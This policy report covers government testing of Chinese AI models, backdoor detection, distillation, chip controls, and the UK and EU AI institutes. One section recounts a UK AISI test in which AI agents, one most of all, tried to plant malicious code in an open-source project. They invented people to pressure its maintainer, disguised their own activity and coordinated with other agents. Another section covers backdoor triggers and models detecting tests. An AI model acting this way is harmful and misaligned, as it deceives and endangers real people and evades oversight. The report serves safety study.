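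Measuring the gap in months also leaves out price. In UK AISI's tests, one full attempt at the 32-step attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

The gap may also vary by subject because of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's weak results in building attacks as support for the allegation that Moonshot trained it on Anthropic's models. A company can't easily copy hacking skills from a service that refuses to demonstrate them. But the scores are weak evidence of copying, because a model with less training in hacking would produce the same ones.

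### Looking for backdoors

The trigger for a backdoor could be a word, a date or the name of an organization, so testers have to guess it or find some sign of it inside the model.

The simplest way to test a foreign model is to send it pairs of requests that differ in one detail. A tester might ask for the code for a bakery's login page, then for the same page for a Taiwanese ministry, and repeat this with several hundred pairs. If a code-checking program finds many more flaws in the ministry's pages, the model is writing less secure code for the ministry. The tester still wouldn't know whether the developer intended this, because training data can also cause it by accident.

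When a model's weights are open, testers can run automated searches for inputs that make a harmful answer more likely, or compare the model's internal activity on suspicious and ordinary requests. They can't do either through an ordinary online service, where they see only the model's answers.

None of these methods can show that a model has no backdoor. If a model behaves well on 300 randomly chosen requests, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 1 percent of requests of that kind. But someone planting a backdoor would choose a trigger that almost never comes up by chance. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a thousand trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years.

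The model may also detect that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. This ability could also keep a backdoor hidden until the model was doing real work.

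The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. IFP calls backdoor testing an open research problem that could use many more staff. CAISI is tasked with searching for backdoors, but its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no results from such a search. CAISI may not have looked, may have found nothing or may have kept the results private. Users can limit the damage from an undiscovered backdoor by restricting which files and networks the model can reach.

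### Counting users abroad

CAISI has measured the adoption of Chinese models mainly by counting downloads. In its first assessment, it reported that downloads of DeepSeek models on sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000 percent, or roughly elevenfold, since January 2025. The initial number of downloads can't be determined from the percentage alone.

The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation made a better comparison because it counted each model's downloads one month after release. Although Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at the time, people had downloaded it only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

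Download counts can understate or overstate how many people use a model. A cloud company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and people who use DeepSeek's app or website don't download the weights. On the other hand, a software team's automated system may download the same file every night for a single user. The count also includes researchers who download a model but never deploy it, including CAISI's testers.

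Modified copies also make a model's users hard to count. Programmers compress a model, retrain it for a particular job and upload the result under another name. If CAISI counts only the original's users, it misses everyone using the copies. If it adds up the users of every copy, it counts many people several times. A company that buys a customer service program may not know that it runs on a Chinese model. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

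Records from services that route requests to many models come closer to measuring use, because they count the text that customers process. On one such service, OpenRouter, Chinese models cost as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones and have attracted many users, according to a think tank report that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (2026) published in translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who shop around for models, so its market shares are weak evidence of what other users, such as hospitals in Brazil, choose.

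A fuller estimate would combine download and routing data with surveys, public contracts and embassy reports. IFP expects that CAISI could do only basic research on foreign adoption, even with a budget of $26 million. It would need help from the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy to get a more complete picture.

### Are the comparisons fair?

A tester who picks the benchmarks can influence the result. V4 Pro looked two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the scores. That rules out dropping a test because a Chinese model did well on it, but CAISI could still have designed a suite that favors the strengths of American models. Outsiders can't check PortBench for such a bias because its tasks are secret, to keep the answers out of training data.

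The private security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI, however, found it well behind at solving hacking puzzles and building attacks. Both findings can be right because finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills.

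The best support for CAISI's result comes from UK AISI, which also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its own set of 70 short cyber tasks. UK AISI found a larger gap on its long simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 performed more like Opus 4.5 from November 2025. CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap is therefore plausible for short tasks but probably too small for long ones.

The safety comparisons are harder to defend as comparisons between models, because CAISI tests closed American models with the developer's filters on and runs the Chinese weights without any added filters. These filters check requests and answers from outside the model. They may account for part of the difference in results, and a company could get better results by running a Chinese model behind good filters of its own.

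CAISI's setup matches what each user receives. OpenAI's service includes filters, while someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computer gets only the model. The comparison is therefore fair for a company choosing between the two. A criminal could also remove the open-weight model's trained refusals, so CAISI describes its misuse results for such models as a lower bound. But CAISI would have to compare Chinese models with American open-weight models such as gpt-oss to learn whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully.

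CAISI turns off the filters on American models for its capability tests, so the public can't use the versions that earned those scores. For a criminal, the American models' advantage over Chinese ones may therefore be smaller than CAISI measured, and the Chinese models may even be more useful.

CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, since its tasks include helping the United States dominate AI standards. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the first DeepSeek results, he said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests hardly supported such a broad claim. The researchers had called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

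CAISI's published results show less bias than the secretary's remarks. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival, that Kimi K2 Thinking won a mathematics test, and that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. A tester determined to promote American products could have left these results out. CAISI's choice of what to study is still one-sided, because it has published no comparable series on the weaknesses of American models.

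### When CAISI stopped publishing

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that the testing continued (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, evidently believed the pause was still in force on June 30, when his office published his letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

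NIST (2026) released CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. The July 8 date on CAISI's website, which seems to contradict the reports of a halt, is the day CAISI finished the assessment. The Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 assessments followed in July and September. By mid-July, then, officials had either ended any halt for Chinese models or begun to allow exceptions.

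CAISI had published its previous two assessments of Chinese models in December and on May 1, so its silence in June would not by itself have shown that anything was wrong. The evidence for a halt comes from the Journal's unnamed sources and from later accounts by members of Congress and Transformer, which may rely partly on the Journal's reporting.

The halt may have lasted longer for some subjects, including political slant. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department about CAISI's "refusal to publish findings on PRC AI content manipulation" (Khanna, 2026). CAISI had by then published two reports on Chinese models since the June story, but neither covered slant. CAISI may also have dropped the subject for another reason months before the halt. Its last published results on slant are those for Kimi K2 Thinking from December 2025, and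 its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, which came out before the halt, did not cover it.

There is no sign that the center has resumed publishing assessments of American models. In early December, NIST's list of the center's publications included the three assessments of Chinese models released since July, but no new assessment of an American one. The halt was a smaller change than it might seem, because the center had rarely published assessments of American models before. The list does include a joint test with Britain from when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute.

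## How governments act on what they find

When CAISI finds that a foreign model is dangerous, it can publish the result or take it to another agency. It cannot remove the model from a government network, keep chips from the developer or freeze the developer's bank accounts. Congress and other departments have those powers and can use them whether or not anyone has tested the model.

### Who holds which power

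| Response | Who can use it in the United States | What it does | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Any agency, including CAISI | Informs people, who may ignore it | The agency's ordinary authority |
| Ban on government use | Congress, the president, agency heads | Removes a product from official systems | Statute or order |
| Procurement rule | Congress and the agencies that write contracting rules | Makes suppliers avoid a product if they want federal work | Procurement law |
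| Export control | BIS | Makes a sale abroad depend on a license | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Investment limit | Treasury | Forbids some US investments in foreign technology and requires notice of others | Fiscal 2026 defense act |
| Sanctions | Treasury, in most cases | Freeze a company's US assets and bar Americans from dealing with it | Emergency powers law of 1977 |
| Diplomacy | State Department, and Commerce on trade | Seeks another government's agreement | The president's constitutional powers |
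| Informal request | Any official | Asks a company to do something, which it may refuse | None needed |

Some of these powers depend on who controls a company rather than on how its products perform. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposed procurement rule on chips from suppliers linked to certain foreign governments. The secretary of defense or commerce would decide which suppliers have such links after consulting intelligence or law enforcement leaders, and the decision would take effect only once published. Contractors would have to look into their supply chains, certify that their products contain none of these chips, and report any they found within 72 hours.

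The Treasury's limits on investment in foreign AI depend partly on how much computing power went into training a system. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), the fiscal 2026 defense act gave the Treasury clear statutory authority over these limits and authorized up to $150 million a year for two years to run them. That yearly amount is fifteen times CAISI's appropriation.

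Sanctions are harsher. They would hurt a company like Alibaba, which does business worldwide, more than a small laboratory that gives its models away. They also can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded.

### DeepSeek on government systems

In December 2025 the U.S. Congress ordered the removal of DeepSeek's application from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which include those that handle classified information. The order, section 6604 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, gave the director of national intelligence 60 days to write standards for the removal. The standards also apply to systems that contractors run for the agencies, and must allow exceptions for national security and research, with precautions.

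The section covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". Read narrowly, this excludes DeepSeek's open weights when an agency runs them on its own servers with another company's software. Unlike the app, which sends whatever a user types to DeepSeek, a downloaded model need not send data anywhere. It can still follow an attacker's instructions, though, which is one of the risks CAISI measured.

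Section 1532 of the same act sets a separate, wider ban for the Pentagon, though lawyers and analysts describe its scope differently. Kraus reads it as a ban on all models from DeepSeek and from companies linked to DeepSeek's funder, plus an instruction to consider limits on other companies from adversary nations. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* reads it as already banning AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to WilmerHale, the ban also binds contractors, and the secretary of defense can waive it case by case for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterintelligence.

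Several governments abroad had acted much earlier and on other legal grounds. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Taiwan told its government agencies not to use the service. Australia's Home Affairs Department ordered its removal from federal government devices a few days later.

CAISI published its first assessment of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025, eleven weeks before the defense act passed. Section 6604 cites no test results, so the text of the law doesn't show whether the assessment influenced lawmakers. Some may have found it persuasive, but House members had already introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025.

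The section just before the ban directs the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI models, including for safety and trustworthiness. Congress did not tie the ban to those standards, so the agencies would have to remove DeepSeek's application even if it met all of them, unless an exception applied.

The DeepSeek ban probably had little direct effect, because few classified networks would have allowed a consumer chatbot from any country. It also does not cover banks, hospitals or state governments.

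### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

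AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case of distillation at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, built 10,750 bilingual examples, and trained an Alibaba model on them.

According to the agencies, the six companies worked on a much larger scale. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which got around American companies' geographic restrictions. When an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

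In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year. In a White House memo that month, Michael Kratsios promised to share information about distillation with American companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them, according to the magazine Security Management. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

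Commerce Department officials then raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, so a company that ignores the restriction breaks its contract. The three agencies needed no special power to publish their advisory, and it does not require anyone to act.

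They recommended that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with cloud companies and other developers, and "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

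The agencies say in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used these two later, for newer versions of V3, but outsiders would need the American companies' records to find out.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson argued that developers everywhere use distillation and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but was willing to hold talks. Stan (2026) reported in *China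 rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry also rejected the accusations. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

The three agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* takes a similar view. It cites Chinese research papers from 2024 to 2026, some by researchers with military ties, that describe how to copy a model's step-by-step reasoning and avoid detection. These papers show that Chinese researchers want to do this and know how, but not how much better the resulting models are.

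Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reaches a similar conclusion from figures Anthropic published in February. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

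Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion that developers of the open American model Olmo 3 used for a comparable stage of training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek collected only about 1.5 to 3.8 billion, which Interconnects expected to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. These figures cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected, and the companies may have collected far more from other developers.

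Copying answers also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that work. The model has to make the attempts itself, so its developer needs the chips to run it. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra writes that copied answers mostly prepare a model for this stage, which produces the largest gains. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that training on rivals' output mainly helps a laboratory catch up, although this can make it easier to overtake them later.

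Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and money, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it saved. The publicly available figures don't support calling it the "core" of their strategy.

CAISI did not co-author the advisory, and its summary cites none of CAISI's tests. Most of the accusations concern accounts, resellers and patterns of use, which a tester cannot see by running a finished model. Nothing in the public record ties CAISI's assessments to the decision to issue the advisory.

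### The November chip rule

Interconnects argues that restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop distillation. One gap in the chip controls let Chinese companies use American chips in other countries' data centers without importing them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule meant to close that gap, took effect on November 19, 2026.

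Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case. The requirement doesn't apply to computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show a shopper or a social media user.

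"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS calculates a chip's total by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total is roughly 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. A few hundred newer chips are enough. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by dividing its chips among several linked buildings.

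The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. The owner of a data center in Malaysia needs a license to start serving a Chinese company above the threshold. Owners who were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid this requirement by reporting their shipments. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls, which gives American diplomats leverage.

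The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the legal power to issue the rule but apparently did not make the decision. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule is already in force, though BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster found that the rule makes contestable claims about whether some earlier data center arrangements were legal.

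BIS's explanation of the rule's purpose cites the danger that advanced AI could help with weapons, espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation, but doesn't cite any CAISI test. CAISI's results on Chinese models' hacking ability fit this concern and may have come up in private discussions, but no public document shows that they influenced the rule.

Ten months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had loosened its policy on selling chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusing licenses for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips with case-by-case review, under certain conditions. The two policies can coexist, but how many chips China should have is a trade and security question that can't be settled with benchmarks.

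It is too early to measure the November rule's effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to Nvidia chips abroad. How much access Moonshot loses will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and how well the agency detects evasion.

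### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, but outsiders don't know what they are.

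Anthropic did publish some cryptography results on November 30, reporting that an internal Claude model had found a new attack on certain lattice problems, a type of mathematics that underlies encryption meant to resist quantum computers. NIST, which sets US encryption standards, announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. But The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency described the published results as separate from unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use. The NSA's request probably concerned the unpublished discoveries.

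OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly on December 5 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They announced no pause and wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. These measures make it harder for the knowledge to spread but leave the companies free to continue the research. The companies may have refused the NSA's request or may still be discussing it.

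The reported request was not a legal order. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a role in a voluntary testing framework, but no power to stop a company's research. Companies still have reason to take such a request seriously because the government is a large customer and has already used export controls on Anthropic's models.

As with software flaws, the NSA might want these weaknesses fixed, or it might keep them secret to use in spying. A small team coordinating with the agency could help it do either.

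The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause at two American companies would delay repairs but might not delay attackers. The case for a short pause is that engineers may need years to replace a widely used code, while an attacker may need only days to use a published flaw.

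The companies found these weaknesses themselves, so the NSA did not need a testing body to find them. NIST's public assessment of the lattice results was reassuring. No public evidence connects that assessment, or any CAISI test, to the request.

### Should testers have the power to enforce?

No public evidence shows that a CAISI finding shaped any of these four decisions. CAISI may have advised the officials involved, since coordinating with other agencies is one of its tasks, but such advice would usually stay private.

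People who favor separating testing from enforcement expect companies to cooperate more freely with an office that can't punish them. When a test goes badly, an engineer can explain why without first asking a lawyer whether the answer might lead to a fine. CAISI's voluntary agreements depend on this kind of openness.

Separating testing from the power to ban can also make findings more credible. Officials who retest a model they have banned have a reason not to find it safe, because they would then have to admit that the ban was no longer needed. A separate tester has less at stake, though CAISI's task of promoting American standards still gives it some interest in the results.

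The drawback of separating testing from enforcement is that nobody has to act on what the testers find. When CAISI found in 2025 that attackers could easily hijack agents running on DeepSeek's models, no regulator had to respond and no bank had to stop using them. Officials with enforcement powers can also cite the results that suit them and ignore the rest.

American transport safety law deals with a similar problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate airlines. When it sends a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Congress could require the same of BIS or the director of national intelligence when CAISI reports a serious danger. Either could still refuse to act, and parts of the reply might have to stay secret.

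## AI institutes and threat offices in other countries

Britain, like the United States, has given its testers no enforcement powers. The European Union has put testing and enforcement in a single AI Office, which can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Most other governments have set up institutes with less money than Britain's and weaker powers than the EU's, and leave monitoring foreign AI largely to their security services.

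### Britain's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce to study the most capable AI models, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts CAISI's budget at a tenth of UK AISI's, apparently by comparing one year of CAISI's funding with the initial £100 million.

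In February 2025, ministers renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute. They told it to concentrate on crime and national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI got similar instructions four months later, but the UK institute kept more of its old subjects. It still lists research on whether models behave as intended, how people could control a model that didn't, and how AI might manipulate its users.

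The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no statute of its own, so ministers could move or close it without a new law. Its place in government may already be changing. House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from the chair of the Commons science committee, is addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, though the institute's website still placed it in DSIT at the end of November.

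DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in the financial year ending in March 2026, then £60 million in each of the next four years. The institute's website still shows the older £66 million figure. DSIT says the later sums are enough "to maintain current operations", but a flat £60 million buys a little less each year as prices rise. The same research budget includes £131 million in 2026/27 for the National Measurement System, which funds laboratories that do work like NIST's. Britain funds the institute separately from those laboratories, whereas CAISI is funded from NIST's budget.

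HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on October 24, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury didn't say how long the money is meant to last, so it can't be added to one year's budget. If the institute spent it evenly over the three years to March 2030, it would have £100 million a year in total.

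The Treasury announced several other security projects the same day, with funding separate from UK AISI's. The largest is a £165 million biosecurity initiative that includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. A new center that looks for software flaws in critical infrastructure will get £70 million, and a program to defend the country with AI agents will get £60 million.

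More than 100 of the institute's employees are technical staff. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with drawing experts into government at lower salaries than companies pay. The institute also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. This access spares it a large cost that CAISI has to pay from its own small budget.

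The institute can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Its first Challenge Fund offered £5 million, in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Companies have added money to another program, the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million and the project's total at more than £27 million. Although the money goes to outside researchers and not to the institute's testers, OpenAI is helping to fund a program run by the body that tests its models, and the institute would find it awkward to lose that support after a harsh report.

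**Access without power.** By March 2026 UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026). Developers have used the results. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none that CAISI discovered.

All of this depends on the companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on November 18, lists the lack of a legal right of access to models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Developers don't have to report incidents, and no official can stop a release, even if the institute judges the model dangerous. The committee wants new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

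American and Chinese companies make most of the most advanced models, so Parliament can't regulate them effectively on its own. A British law could require companies to test a model before selling it in Britain. But it would have little effect on a Chinese developer that had already put its model's weights online, and an American company might delay its British launch.

UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, that advises the public and handles serious cyberattacks. GCHQ also intercepts foreign communications, as the NSA does in the United States. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Staff with that background know what real attackers find difficult, which helps them design realistic tests.

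The institute has also had unusually direct access to the prime minister through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government had not yet named a new adviser.

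The institute still had direct access to the prime minister in November. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), its current directors, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI may advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they called this highly uncertain. They also found "significant limitations" in present safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it.

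Burnham then proposed four principles for an international agreement (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One is that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the developers' laboratories. He wants to pursue the agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. The principles don't yet give UK AISI any new power.

### The July 2026 test that reached real people

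UK AISI made its most serious known mistake during a routine test of hacking ability. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, the institute ran seven models on the two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In such a test, an agent works alone over many steps and must reach a target such as a protected piece of data.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the testers switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Both choices help testers find the most a model can do, but together they left little to stop an agent from causing harm outside the test.

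From July 25 to July 28, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates can't be used to predict how often the models would do this elsewhere, because they come from one unusual task and a single agent took most of the actions during one long effort.

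That agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers or employees who decide which changes to accept, and submitted its code on GitHub. It then invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

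The agent also sent people messages and files designed to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful programs. In another case, an agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the notes and used the accounts the first agent had left behind. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it conceded that several cases had come close to causing harm.

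Nobody had told the agents to deceive people or told them not to, since the testers hadn't thought a prohibition necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. That can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

The institute discovered the problem on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the activity had gone on for about three days, and no system had been monitoring the agents as they worked.

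Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring". He saw the same failure in recent accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, even though their agents had reached the internet in different ways. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organization Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but also faulted the monitoring. The two views are compatible, because a tester can have good reasons to connect a dangerous agent to the internet and still need someone who can stop it at once.

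The institute has largely accepted this. It now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, is building monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It is also rechecking older tests for similar behavior it may have missed, and it asked the research group METR for an outside review.

When the AI Security Institute disclosed the incident, it couldn't be certain when the main agent had understood that its actions were real, or how much the agent had believed that its victims were part of a fictional exercise. The evidence the institute had analyzed by then was mixed.

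CAISI runs the same kind of risk when it tests models with reduced safeguards, and the EU AI Office will too if it uses its new powers to obtain such models.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision of January 24, 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office enforces the EU's AI Act, which came into force that August. It supervises general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) that developers offer in the EU, wherever those developers are based.

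All developers of such models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Great American AI Act draft.

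These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office has since been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can even make a developer withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

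If a developer refused to give the AI Office access, the office could open a case, and the refusal alone would be grounds for a fine. If a developer refused UK AISI or CAISI, the institute could complain to ministers or wait for the public release.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on July 27. It is best known for delaying the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, most of those rules will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028. From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent.

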